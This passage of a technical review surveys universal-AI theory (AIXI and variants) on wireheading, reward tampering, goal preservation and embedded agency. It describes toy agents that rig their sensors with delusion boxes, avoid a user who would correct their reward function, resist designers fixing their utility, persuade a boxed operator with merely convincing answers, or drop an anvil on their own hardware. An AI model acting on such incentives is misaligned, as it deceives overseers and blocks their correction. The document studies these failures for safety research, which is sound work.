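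Like AIXI, the agent also has a reason to stop the environment from rewriting its program, because it needs to keep choosing its actions intelligently. Ring and Orseau conclude that it may be the best basis for an artificial general intelligence. But its goal doesn't include doing tasks for people, so it is of little use to someone who wants a floor cleaned.

### Goals about the world behind the observations

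Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed a way to give an agent a task without giving it a reason to deceive itself. The agent would learn a model of its environment and calculate utility from that model. Hibbard compared this to how he cared about his dogs when they were out of sight. He judged their happiness by his belief that they were resting in the kitchen, not by what he could see at that moment.

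The model usually leaves some facts uncertain, so the agent averages over the possibilities:

$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q)\; u_q(h, z)$$

Here $h$ is the history of actions and observations, $q$ is the agent's model, and $z$ is one possible account of the model's hidden states. The agent scores each possible account and weights the score by that account's probability.

In one of Hibbard's two examples, the agent can directly observe a switch that is reset at random every four steps. The agent scores 1 whenever it guesses the switch's next position correctly. If it watches the switch, it can be right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, for an average of 0.875. It can also feed itself false readings, but then it loses track of the switch and its average falls to 0.5. The agent keeps watching the switch because its utility function refers to the switch in its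 model, so false readings don't count as success.

Randomness in the world is important here. Hibbard points out that in a deterministic world, an agent that had finished learning would gain nothing from further observation. It would then lose its reason not to deceive itself, though it would still have no reason to do so.

The argument depends on the designer being able to describe the right part of a model that does not exist yet. Hibbard imagines a utility function that scores 1 when John Smith is healthy. The agent must first learn a model of the world, then find John Smith and his health in it. The description may match nothing in the model, or the wrong thing, such as his medical records. Hibbard accepts that the method cannot work in an arbitrary environment that the designer knows nothing about, but he expects it to work for agents that people build to act in the physical world.

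Hibbard replies that a reward input also relies on a hidden assumption, that the environment will accurately indicate what the agent should do. This is fair, but his examples are a weak test of the shared-feature view. The agents in them learn small networks of true-or-false variables, which is far from considering every computable world. He also offers the examples as demonstrations, not as proof for a broad class of agents.

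Daniel Dewey drew a related contrast in 2011. In Hibbard's summary, Dewey argued that reward-maximising agents will alter their environments to get reward whether or not they achieve what their designers intended. Dewey's alternative agent keeps a pool of possible utility functions and learns from experience which to weight most heavily.

Dewey also described observation-utility maximisers, agents with a single fixed utility function over histories. A reward maximiser values pressing a button if it expects the button to produce a stream of 1s. An observation-utility maximiser uses its utility function to score the whole history, including the button press, and can score it zero despite the 1s.

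In theory, such a rule always exists for a task that some fixed policy can perform reliably. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that one can reward only the exact actions that complete the task. In their small grid world, the agent would get reward only if it steps up, steps right and stops. Anyone who could write that rule could program the actions directly and would not need a learning agent. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, which more recently extended AIXI to other utility functions, has a similar limit, because someone still has to choose the right function.

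### Would the agent change its goal?

An agent with a well-chosen utility function might still replace it with one that is easier to satisfy. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) considers a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface. The bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

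Suppose two agents receive this offer with ten games left. Each has a function that scores 1 per win, and expects to win six of the games if it keeps that function. After the change, an agent would no longer care which moves it made and would win half a game on average.

Both agents understand chess equally well, predict the same games, and value their present course at 6. The first agent scores future games by whatever utility function it will have at the time, so it values the change at 10 and types the command. The second scores them by its present utility function, so it values the change at 0.5 and does not type it.

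Everitt and colleagues call the first kind of agent hedonistic and the second realistic. They also describe an ignorant agent, which uses its present function but doesn't realise that the change would affect how it acts later.

| Agent | Function it uses to score later games | Wins it expects after the change | Value of refusing | Value of accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The new one | 0.5 | 6 | 10 |
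| Realistic | The present one | 0.5 | 6 | 0.5 |
| Ignorant | The present one | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The ignorant agent has no preference, so it might type the command by accident.

Everitt and colleagues prove that an optimal realistic agent makes only harmless changes to itself. Suppose a new policy would choose worse actions than the present one after some possible observation, as measured by the original utility function. The agent foresees this, so adopting the policy has a lower expected value than keeping the present one, and the agent does not adopt it. Any policy it does adopt must therefore act as well as the original. The same reasoning applies to every later change.

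Hibbard had proved a weaker result, for agents that change themselves only when they expect a strict improvement. The later theorem also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily.

The theorem assumes that the agent knows which of its actions would modify it and what the effects would be, and that the environment does not react to the modification itself. Under these conditions, an agent that cares about winning at chess will keep caring about it. But the theorem does not rule out the agent altering the chess program to report victories, because this changes the agent's evidence but not its utility function.

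Keeping its goal does not stop a reward maximiser from using a delusion box. A realistic agent whose utility is its reward will keep that utility function, and the function gives it every reason to use the box. Goal preservation protects bad goals just as well as good ones. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent would also resist designers who wanted to correct a mistake in its utility function.

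### Learning the goal from reward

Designers often find it easier to reward good results than to write down a utility function. Everitt and Hutter tried to keep this advantage in their value reinforcement learner, the agent mentioned earlier that treats reward as evidence about a utility function. However, they prove that if such an agent simply maximises expected utility after updating on whatever reward it receives, it behaves exactly like an ordinary reward maximiser.

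Their chess example shows why. The agent can reach a neutral position or lose the game, and it considers two utility functions. It gives a probability of 2/3 to the correct one, which assigns −1 to a loss, and 1/3 to a mistaken one, which assigns 1 to a loss. Both assign 0 to the neutral position.

The agent can lose on purpose and rig its sensor to report a reward of 1. A reward of 1 after a loss fits only the mistaken function, so the agent would become certain that losing is good and would value the result at 1. The neutral position is worth only 0, so the agent loses and rigs the sensor, creating false evidence for a goal that is easier to satisfy.

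Everitt and Hutter prevent this by making the agent compare two predictions before it acts: the reward it expects its sensor to report, and the reward its beliefs about the utility function imply. With the rigged sensor, the first prediction is a reward of 1 for certain, and the second is 1 with probability 1/3 and −1 otherwise. The predictions disagree, so the agent is not allowed to take the action.

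The agent is still allowed to lose honestly, but it values that at 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × (−1) = −1/3, so it prefers the neutral position. Everitt and Hutter prove that an agent under this restriction values every permitted action by its current beliefs about the utility function, and so gains nothing by manipulating the evidence. It can still learn from rewards it did not rig. They compare this to checking a fridge for milk, where seeing the milk should change your belief about whether there is any, but deciding to look should not.

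They also tested the restriction in a toy model with 20 states and 10 possible utility functions. The ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state in which its sensor falsely reported the highest reward. Under most settings, the restricted agent could choose only states where its sensor did not distort the reward.

The method works only if designers build the agent's beliefs so that the two predictions agree whenever the sensor is working properly. Everitt and Hutter leave open whether this can be done with universal priors over both environments and utility functions. Their theorem also covers only a single action followed by a single reward, so it does not yet apply to a universal agent with a long life.

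A more awkward problem appears in their appendix. The candidate utility functions may include one that scores the output of the delusion box. This function refers to the state of the world, as Hibbard recommended, but the part it refers to is the rigged signal. An agent with this goal would wirehead without misunderstanding anything.

No reward could count as evidence against such a function either, because the function always matches the reward that arrives. This is the camera hypothesis again, now as a theory of what the agent should value. Everitt and Hutter can exclude the function by admitting only utility functions that ignore the state of the box, or they can hope that its prior weight is too small to matter. Both options depend on the designer's starting assumptions.

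### Tracing the routes to reward

These proposals use different mathematics, which makes them hard to compare. The 2021 analysis by Everitt and colleagues represents them all as causal diagrams, in which arrows run from each of the agent's choices to the things it affects. An agent can gain by influencing something only if a path leads from one of its choices, through that thing, to whatever it maximises. The absence of such a path therefore proves that the agent has no reason to interfere with that thing, but the presence of one doesn't prove that it has a reason.

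Their main example is a grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks. Two tiles let the agent switch the reward for rocks or diamonds between −1 and 1. If the agent passes a third tile, where the user stands, the user corrects both settings.

| How the agent plans | The two special tiles | The user |
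|---|---|---|
| Maximises whatever reward it will receive | Sets both rewards to 1 | Has no use for the correction |
| Uses its present reward function, and foresees how a change would affect its later actions | Leaves them alone | Avoids the user |
| Uses its present reward function, and plans as if it would still control its later actions | Leaves them alone | Does not avoid the user |
| Tries to learn the intended reward function | Leaves them alone | Visits at once, if it trusts the user |

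The second agent is the realistic agent of the earlier theorem. It protects its reward function from its own interference and from the user's correction, even though the function is wrong. The third is easier to correct because it is deliberately designed to ignore, when planning, that a corrected agent would act differently. Including this change in its forecasts would not help designers who expect to make mistakes.

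The results for agents that plan with their present reward function hold only if that function influences the world solely through the agent's actions. If other agents can inspect the function, the agent may want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate. An agent with foresight may also change its reward function if it could learn something useful about the world from the user's reaction. Agents that instead try to learn the intended reward function have a reason to seek more information about what the user wants, and they could get it by forceful interrogation.

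A second version of the grid deals with false observations. The agent sees only four tiles, and it can step on a special tile to cover part of its view with a picture of a diamond. The most rewarding plan is to cover all four parts with fake diamonds and walk to the goal area.

Everitt and colleagues adapt Hibbard's proposal and calculate reward from the agent's beliefs about where the diamonds are. This could give the agent an incentive to corrupt its beliefs, but not if it plans with its present predictive model, as if it would keep using that model. The reward function must also interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. Otherwise, the agent could look for beliefs that the function misinterprets as success.

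### A reward maximiser in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, by Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Hutter, keeps reward as the agent's goal but restricts what the agent can gain by pursuing it. The design is the sealed room mentioned earlier, where the agent exchanges text with the operator, who enters its rewards. Opening the door ends the task, or episode, and sets any remaining rewards to 0. The agent maximises only the current episode's reward, which is already settled by the time it could affect the outside world.

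The physical room is not enough, because the agent acts on its beliefs about the room. It might suspect that its true reward is the number stored in the computer's memory, and that it could persuade the operator to start a process outside the room that would later change that number. Such a model could fit everything the agent had seen, as in the camera example.

Cohen and his co-authors therefore change the prior. The agent considers models that may use unlimited memory between episodes but only a fixed amount within each one. Each extra unit of memory within an episode multiplies a model's weight by a number $\beta$ between 0 and 1. A model that treats the outside world as frozen while the door is shut needs less memory, so it gets more weight.

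They prove that as $\beta$ approaches 0, it becomes almost certain that the agent will eventually plan only with harmless models. In a harmless model, nothing the agent causes outside during an episode can affect that episode's reward. They also prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, who chooses its actions in some episodes so that it can learn.

For their safety result, Cohen and his co-authors assume but do not prove that every sufficiently accurate model that is not harmless needs more memory than the true one. This is plausible, since such a model must represent events outside the room as well as inside it. Their empirical support is indirect. Among the better-performing agents on a public leaderboard, those in larger environments used more memory. They also assume that the computer stays intact, and their result does not cover how the agent behaves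 before it settles on harmless models.

If the assumption holds, a very general agent can maximise reward without seeking power over the outside world. This goes against the view that power-seeking is a shared feature of general agents, and the change of goal is quite small. But the agent still wants the operator to enter a high number, so it has a reason to give convincing answers, and correct ones only as far as the operator can tell the difference. The design therefore limits the damage reward hacking can do but does not remove the motive for it.

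### Why the problem may survive a change of goal

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, reviewed the literature on wireheading in 2014 and concluded that the problem remained unsolved for self-improving agents above a certain level of capability. Many researchers believed that such agents would choose not to wirehead, but he did not think they had shown this.

The case for his conclusion begins with the difficulty of specifying a thing separately from its measure. Tim Tyler has illustrated this with a thermometer. A designer can easily give a machine the goal of a high reading. To give it the goal of a warm room, the designer has to rule out holding a match under the bulb, repainting the scale and every other way to get a high reading in a cold room. The designer can rule out the tricks that come to mind, but a more capable agent can find others.

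Hibbard's agent, the value reinforcement learner and the agent with belief-based reward all face this difficulty, because each needs a designer to identify the right part of the world, exclude the wrong utility functions or interpret the agent's beliefs. Everitt and Hutter warn that any agent that learns its goal from a signal, including human actions or advice, may manipulate the signal to learn an easier goal. On this argument, replacing reward with utility moves the weak point from the reward signal to the definition of utility.

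Goal preservation may also be less dependable than the chess example suggests. James Miller, Yampolskiy and Olle Häggström have argued that an agent might change its utility function to bargain, make credible promises, or make and resist threats. Suppose an agent wants to produce steel, and a neighbour will share a mine only with an agent whose program really values fair division. The agent expects to make 5 tonnes without the mine and 8 if it adopts the new goal, even after giving some of the ore away, so the change is worth making by its present utility function.

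This does not contradict the theorem, which assumes that the environment cannot react to the agent's goals. That assumption excludes worlds where agents can inspect one another's programs, and in such a world keeping its goals could put an agent at a disadvantage. But the argument gives little support to wireheading. The steel-making agent changes its goal because it cares about steel, and a neighbour would have no reason to share a mine with an agent whose utility function always returned 1.

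Yampolskiy's conclusion is best supported as a claim about what designers know how to build. The knowledge-seeking agent has universal beliefs and avoids the delusion box, but nobody can assign it a task. The proposals for agents that can be assigned tasks either work only in small worlds or depend on a specification that nobody can yet write for the real world.

The shared-feature view makes a stronger claim, that generality itself produces the failure. But an agent whose goal really was a clean floor would gain nothing from showing its camera a false picture of one, however capable it became. Greater capability makes a badly specified goal more dangerous because the agent finds more ways to satisfy it, but it does not turn a goal about the floor into a goal about the camera.

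## What goes wrong when the agent is part of the world it acts in?

A robot with a well-chosen goal might still wreck the computer that runs it. AIXI remains a dualist agent, separate from its environment, whatever its goal. But any machine people build will be embedded in its environment, which can heat, copy, inspect or break it.

### Playing the world like a video game

*Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, illustrates a dualist agent with Alexei, who plays a video game that he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold every possible game in his mind, and is unsure only about which one he is playing. He never has to think about himself, because nothing in the game can reach his brain.

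AIXI is in the same position because its hypotheses are programs that take its actions as input. These programs don't have to include a source for the actions, and they can't change how the agent chooses the next one. The action rule also assumes that AIXI will choose the best action in every later cycle, whatever happens in the meantime.

The environments AIXI considers are all programs, and no program can exactly compute AIXI's choices, so none of these environments can contain AIXI itself. The bounded version, AIXI*tl*, is computable, but it considers only small programs and is far too big to be one of them. This matters because the theorems about how well AIXI learns assume that the true environment is among those it considers.

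### The anvil problem

Suppose a robot running an approximation of AIXI is holding an anvil over its own computer. *The Problem with AIXI* uses a dialogue to discuss what the robot would expect to happen if it dropped the anvil. Rob speaks for the author and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Xia is an invented defender of AIXI. Rob thinks the robot might expect to keep seeing the laboratory, or to see it more clearly with the camera lens out of the way, but would not expect its own reasoning to stop.

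Xia suggests reducing the robot's reward whenever it starts to lift the anvil. Rob replies that this teaches the robot what its programmers think is dangerous, so it will ignore dangers they would miss. The robot also learns little about a permanent loss from small, temporary punishments. If it suspects a large reward lies at the bottom of a cliff, it may jump to find out. If punishment only comes when someone's hand is near the button, a good learner will test what happens when nobody is there.

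AIXI can consider a program in which every reward is 0 after the anvil falls, since such a program is easy to write. But it has no experience that favours this program over one in which rewards continue. People have no experience of their own death either, but Rob points out that he has seen others die and believes he is like them. AIXI could watch a hundred identical computers being crushed without concluding that its own decisions depend on such a computer.

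Hutter has long argued that AIXI would not drop the anvil, because people who believed in an immaterial soul mostly got along fine. Cole Wyeth, who worked with him on extending AIXI to other utility functions, at first disagreed. They eventually found that they had made different assumptions about how AIXI continues after something forces it to take an action it would not have chosen.

*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) illustrates the problem with a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its hardware and makes it misbehave. Suppose that work in a radioactive room earns a reward of 1 if the robot acts as it intended and 0 if radiation changes its action, which happens half the time. Work in a safe room always earns 0.7. The robot should choose the safe room, because the radioactive one earns only 0.5 on average. But ordinary AIXI learns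 from its record that correct actions in the radioactive room earn 1 and wrong ones earn 0. It always expects to take the correct action next time, so it expects a reward of 1 there and keeps going back.

Wyeth and Hutter's variant, hardened AIXI, uses its past percepts to recalculate what it would have chosen in each earlier cycle. If the robot acted differently, hardened AIXI treats the difference as a fact about the environment. It can therefore learn that radiation changes half its actions, and it values the room at 0.5. Wyeth proved that if a computable process corrupts its actions, hardened AIXI does exactly as well as ordinary AIXI would in an environment that included that process.

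Wyeth expects that engineers could use this to teach the agent to avoid the anvil. They would interfere harmlessly with its hardware and let it see its actions change, and it would infer that crushing the hardware would change them permanently. This inference is plausible but not part of the proof. Wyeth concedes that ordinary AIXI may destroy itself, and that even the hardened version cannot believe that a computer produces its choices. He has also been unable to prove that approximations would be stable. An approximation that received more computing power might mistake its own earlier, poorer choices for interference.

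### Bargaining with someone who can read the agent's code

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described a game that AIXI*tl* would lose no matter how long it trained. A robot has cargo worth $1, and a trader has cargo worth $100. The trader will swap only after finding a simple program in the first eight registers of the robot's memory that guarantees the robot will drop its cargo. A trivial robot with a fixed list of instructions gets the $100 cargo, but AIXI*tl* never does, because it controls only what goes into the output register and cannot replace its own code with the required program.

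In another of Soares's games, an agent can take one prize from a box, or all ten if it does a large computation to open the box. The prizes are destroyed if a thermometer detects that the agent is too hot. AIXI*tl* runs a vast number of policies in every cycle, so it cannot choose to stay cool by computing less.

Wyeth replies that exact AIXI has no code to read, because no program implements it. He adds that people would do no better, since most patients could not produce a certain brain-scan pattern at will, even if a doctor would treat them only when the scan showed it. He thinks such situations almost never arise, and that an approximation of AIXI could handle them about as well as people do if it could choose some of its own computations. He argues that an approximation with this ability would learn which computations produce heat in the thermometer game, and that the game is unfair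 to an approximation without it.

The comparison with people is fair, but the absence of code does not settle the question. Soares argues that a physical agent has properties that others can observe and that its chosen outputs do not control. Exact AIXI would have the same problem in a world that could run it.

Wyeth accepts that AIXI does not model an agent that improves itself, and he no longer believes that the theory of AIXI can directly address limited computing power. He tried to design an AIXI that advised a weaker reasoner, but concluded that an agent with unlimited computing power has too little need to limit its computation for the design to be informative. He also offers a harder version of the thermometer game, in which heat damages the agent's hardware and changes its decisions. Ordinary AIXI would not learn to predict this, for the same reason that it keeps returning to the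 radioactive room.

### An agent that concludes its actions do nothing

In *AIXI and Existential Despair*, Paul Christiano predicts that a physical approximation of AIXI would come to doubt that its decisions affect anything. He imagines the agent as a computer in an indestructible box, with one input wire and one output wire. The universe outside follows simple laws that the agent can discover. After describing the universe, the agent needs another 10,000 bits to pick out the signals on the wires.

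| Model | Effect of the agent's chosen outputs | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | They set the signal on the output wire | About 10,000 bits longer than Model 2 |
| 2 | None, because physics already determines the signal, including what the computer does | Shortest |
| 3 | None, unless the agent outputs one particular string, which brings a large reward | In between |

Models 1 and 2 fit the agent's history equally well, since the computer in the box does produce the signal on the output wire. Model 2 is about 10,000 bits shorter, so it gets about $2^{10,000}$ times as much weight. But in Model 2 every action leads to the same reward, so the agent's choice depends on the other models. Many strange ones like Model 3 are much shorter than Model 1. Christiano expects the agent to try one meaningless string after another in the hope of a reward.

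Wyeth replied in a comment on the essay that AIXI receives its actions as free input, so a program needs no extra length to explain them. He also expects models in which actions have no effect to cancel out of the calculation. He accepts that the argument may apply where something can corrupt the agent's actions, or where an agent predicts its actions and percepts as a single sequence.

These replies do not settle the question. The actions may add nothing to Model 1's length, but Model 1 still has to specify where in the physical world they take effect, which makes it long. Model 2 does cancel out exactly, but Model 3 cancels only if an equally short program punishes the same string. Christiano thinks it very unlikely that all the strange models balance in this way, though neither he nor Wyeth offers a proof.

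Exact AIXI avoids this problem because Model 2 has to calculate the agent's outputs from physics, and no program can calculate exact AIXI's outputs. The argument is therefore about approximations. Christiano thinks an approximation might also avoid the problem. It can check Model 1 against almost every signal on the output wire, but it has time to work out only a few of Model 2's predictions, so Model 2 leaves more of the record unexplained. He doubts that this would help for long if the agent could watch its own hardware.

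### Death as missing probability

AIXI's mathematics already contains something that works like death. Some of the programs AIXI considers stop printing percepts partway through, so the probabilities of all possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. Mathematicians call such a set of probabilities a semimeasure. If AIXI gives probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2 to the only two possible percepts, the missing 0.1 is its estimate of the probability that no percept will arrive.

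In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret this missing probability as the agent's chance of dying, because an agent that receives no more percepts takes no more actions. They prove that it affects a reward maximiser's choices exactly as a permanent state with a reward of 0 would. Nobody has to choose the value 0, because a percept that never arrives adds nothing to expected reward.

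As a result, the agent's attitude to death depends on the scale of its rewards. Suppose an agent stands on a cliff with ten cycles left. It knows that staying gives a reward of 0.5 per cycle and that jumping kills it at once. The designer then subtracts 1 from every reward.

| Reward scale | Value of staying | Value of jumping | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 10 × 0.5 = 5 | 0 | Stay |
| −1 to 0 | 10 × (−0.5) = −5 | 0 | Jump |
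| −1 to 0, with death as an explicit state that pays −1 per cycle | −5 | 10 × (−1) = −10 | Stay |

Subtracting the same amount from every reward usually leaves an agent's choices unchanged, because every plan loses equally, but here the implicit reward for death stays at 0 while the others fall. Martin and his co-authors prove that an agent that already knows its environment avoids certain, immediate death if its rewards cannot be negative, and seeks it if they are all negative. They tentatively suggest negative rewards as a safeguard, since the agent would destroy itself once it became capable enough, but they acknowledge that a suicidal agent would be dangerous too.

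An agent that has to learn its environment becomes more confident of its safety the longer it survives. Suppose AIXI gives equal probability to a safe world and to an otherwise identical one that has a 10% chance of killing it each cycle. After surviving 20 cycles, it gives the dangerous world a probability of only about 11%, even if it is in that world. Only its death could count in favour of the dangerous world, and it cannot learn from that. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying approaches 0 for the actions it takes. It may still believe that jumping off a cliff would kill it, because it gets no evidence about jumping if it never jumps.

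AIXI can therefore assign some probability to its percepts ending when the anvil falls. *The Problem with AIXI* objects that for every program that halts, a shorter one fits the same past and continues, so AIXI will never strongly expect an ending it has not seen. Wyeth replies that this overlooks programs that stop producing output without halting. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, even a small chance of death counts against dropping the anvil, but AIXI will still drop it if it expects enough reward from the experiment.

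### Predicting actions and percepts together

One way to remove AIXI's dualism is to make its hypotheses predict its actions as well as its percepts, instead of treating the actions as free input. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies an agent of this kind, called joint AIXI, which applies the universal prior to the whole sequence of alternating actions and percepts.

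When joint AIXI considers an action, it updates its beliefs as if it had observed that action:

$$w_i(h,a) = \frac{w_i\,\nu_i(h,a)}{\sum_j w_j\,\nu_j(h,a)}$$

Here $h$ is the history so far, $a$ is the action, $w_i$ is the starting weight of hypothesis $i$, and $\nu_i(h,a)$ is the probability that hypothesis $i$ gives to the history followed by the action. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely so far, and the first gives a 90% chance that the agent will press left while the second gives 10%. When the agent considers pressing left, the probability of the first hypothesis rises to 90%, whereas ordinary AIXI would leave it at 50%.

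Joint AIXI thus judges an action partly by what the action would reveal about the world. This is a form of evidential decision theory. AIXI follows causal decision theory, which counts only what an action would cause.

Researchers had usually assumed that joint AIXI would fail, but had not proved it. They worried because the agent's actions come from a calculation that none of its hypotheses can reproduce, so the true sequence of actions and percepts is not among the possibilities it considers. Wyeth and Hutter could find no useful guarantee about the actions, so they assumed the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions.

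In their test environment, the agent sends 0 or 1 and receives the same digit as its reward, a rule that a person would notice almost immediately. They adapt a 2011 theorem by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane to prove that for some infinite sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictions never settle on the copied digit. The probability it gives to an unbroken run of correct copies falls towards 0 as the run gets longer. For ordinary AIXI, this probability never falls below a fixed positive number, because its hypotheses include a program that copies the action, and every round confirms that hypothesis.

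Normalising joint AIXI's probabilities for the next symbol, which means rescaling them to add up to 1, changes the result. Suppose the agent gives 0.6 to the correct digit and 0.01 to the wrong one, leaving 0.39 unassigned. Normalisation raises the correct digit's probability to 0.6/0.61, or about 0.98. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the normalised agent learns to predict any deterministic environment that keeps producing percepts, even if an adversary picks the actions.

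Together, the two theorems show what goes wrong in the copying environment. Joint AIXI eventually gives the correct digit far more probability than the wrong one, but it keeps giving substantial probability to no digit arriving at all. If missing probability means death, the agent still expects a substantial chance of dying even after it has learned which digit is correct.

It is unknown whether joint AIXI would behave badly in practice, because it would choose its own actions and might never choose a sequence that makes its predictions fail. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that normalisation works as well in environments that involve chance, but leave the question open. They also have no guarantee that the agent learns quickly. Their theorems are about predicting percepts, so they do not show how much reward the agent would collect.

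### Letting the agent appear in its own hypotheses

A more ambitious fix makes the hypotheses as powerful as the agent. It uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle.

Such questions can easily lead to contradictions. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether the program itself will print 1 with a probability above 50%, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Either fixed answer would be wrong. But a reflective oracle may answer at random when the probability is exactly at the threshold. If it returns yes half the time, the program prints 1 with a probability of exactly 50%, which is consistent with the oracle answering at random.

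In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) use reflective oracles to solve an old problem in game theory. Each player needs beliefs that give some probability to what the other players will actually do, but the others choose their strategies by reasoning about that player. The researchers construct a set of strategies that includes every computable strategy and the best strategies for players who are uncertain which strategies in the set they face.

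In a known game that repeats forever, players with these beliefs eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. For unknown games, Wyeth and colleagues prove a similar result for players who draw one hypothesis at random from their beliefs and act on it for a while. The strategies are limit-computable, so programs can at least approximate them.

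Reflective AIXI is a version of AIXI that uses a reflective oracle. Wyeth and Hutter consider it an excellent approach to embeddedness because the agent's own behaviour is no longer too complex for its hypotheses. However, it still assumes unlimited computation, a serious limitation that makes it unclear how the agent would reason about improving itself. There are also many possible reflective oracles, and nobody has found a clear reason to prefer one.

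#### Agents that predict themselves

*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent called Self-AIXI that is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. Self-AIXI predicts what it will actually do later and picks the best next action on that basis, whereas AIXI assumes that its later choices will be the best ones.

The paper sets out conditions under which Self-AIXI comes to behave like AIXI, but Wyeth finds gaps in the argument. It requires the agent's real policy to be among those the agent considers, and the paper gives no example of a set of policies that meets this requirement. Reflective oracles fill that gap. The paper also makes an assumption about situations the agent has never entered, and Wyeth says this essentially assumes the conclusion.

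He illustrates the second gap with an agent that wants to cross from one island to another. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose staying is worth 0.5, reaching the other island 1 and drowning 0. AIXI plans to jump and then swim, so it values jumping at 1. An agent that gives itself only a 40% chance of choosing to swim values jumping at 0.4, so it stays and never finds out that it would have swum.

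The agent could avoid this by assuming that it will carry out its plans, but then it could not learn that radiation changes its actions. Wyeth's own proposal, self-reflective AIXI, combines the single sequence of actions and percepts with a reflective oracle. This agent can learn about the radiation without the recalculation that hardened AIXI uses. Wyeth tried to prove that it would act almost optimally if it trusted itself enough, but he later marked the proof as broken and doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

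#### Agents that resemble one another

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends the same idea to worlds with several agents. Each hypothesis describes a complete universe that includes the agent, so what the agent learns about itself can change its beliefs about the other agents.

In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Defecting scores higher whatever the other player does, so ordinary AIXI defects once it has learned the rules. An embedded agent playing an exact copy of itself expects the copy to make the same choice, so it cooperates, expecting 3 points rather than the 1 it would expect from defecting. If it instead thinks the other player will make the same choice with probability $p$, its expected score is $3p$ for cooperating and $5 - 4p$ for defecting,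 so it cooperates when $p$ is above 5/7, or about 71%.

The paper proves that an agent with a universal prior over whole universes always expects some similarity between its policy and its surroundings, because a universe with similar agents has a shorter description than one with unrelated agents. With reflective oracles, the agents can predict one another consistently, and they eventually come close to an equilibrium in which each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs about the universe. This does not guarantee high reward, since those beliefs may still be wrong about actions that nobody takes. The theorems also assume idealised universal agents with no limit on computation.

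#### An agent made of the world's own memory

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, who introduced the delusion box, took a more radical approach in 2012. In their most extreme model, the universe is a computer and the agent is some of the bits in its memory. The rules that run everything else also run the agent and can overwrite it. The model therefore includes the limits on computation that the other repairs leave out.

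Wyeth and Hutter agree that the theory seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little. Wyeth has argued elsewhere that if the designer cares about every physical detail of a machine, and not just its policy, choosing the best machine is an engineering problem. A general theory of decisions may then be of little help.

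### Does the fault lie in dualism?

Ordinary AIXI fails to learn that radiation changes its actions because of its dualism. Hardened AIXI and self-reflective AIXI can both learn this while still considering every computable environment, so the design-specific view is right about this failure.

Every agent that is physically part of a computable world has fewer computational resources than that world, so it cannot calculate everything that might matter and must decide what to leave out. Reflective oracles don't solve this problem, because they assume it doesn't arise. Others may also be able to observe an agent's heat, code or brain activity, whether the agent is a person or AIXI*tl*. These difficulties come from being physical, so a narrow chess program on a laptop has them too. They give little support to the claim that generality causes AIXI's failures.

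Unlike the earlier difficulties, the swimmer's is one AIXI avoids, because it takes its own future choices for granted. An agent that can doubt itself may never try something it could do safely. AIXI can also refuse to try things when it is unsure about the environment, and removing its dualism would not change that.

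## Can any agent learn to act well in every environment?

AIXI can perform badly forever, even with an accurate reward signal and hardware that never breaks, because it sees only the results of the actions it takes. Most theorems about this failure concern a version of AIXI that runs forever and gives later rewards less weight. The value of a plan is then a weighted average of its expected future rewards, and lies between 0 and 1.

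### A belief the agent never tests

Suppose a robot has a routine that earns 0.3 per cycle. Its prior assigns a probability of 0.8 to the hypothesis that any deviation from the routine brings a reward of 0 for ever, and divides the other 0.2 among all the usual programs.

Keeping to the routine is worth 0.3. A deviation is worth nothing if the gloomy hypothesis is true and at most 1 if it is false, so its expected value is at most 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. The robot therefore keeps to its routine and faces the same comparison in the next cycle.

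Experience cannot change the odds. Leike and Hutter construct the gloomy hypothesis so that, while the agent keeps to its routine, it predicts exactly what the usual programs predict when combined. If both give a probability of $p$ to everything the robot has seen, Bayes' rule gives the gloomy hypothesis a new probability of

$$\frac{0.8\,p}{0.8\,p + 0.2\,p} = 0.8.$$

The $p$ cancels, so the probability is still 0.8 after a million cycles. The robot could tell the two accounts apart only by deviating from its routine, and it will not do that unless it comes to expect 0.2 or less from the routine.

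Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior and prove that one exists for every computable policy. It still counts as a universal prior because every computable environment keeps some weight, here a fifth of its usual amount. If the routine predicts only every third digit of a binary sequence correctly, AIXI earns 1/3 per cycle, while random guessing earns 1/2.

Leike and Hutter contrast this with pure prediction, where a bad choice of universal machine causes Solomonoff's method to make only a limited number of extra errors. AIXI learns to accurately predict the 0.3 from its routine, but it might not learn what would happen if it deviated.

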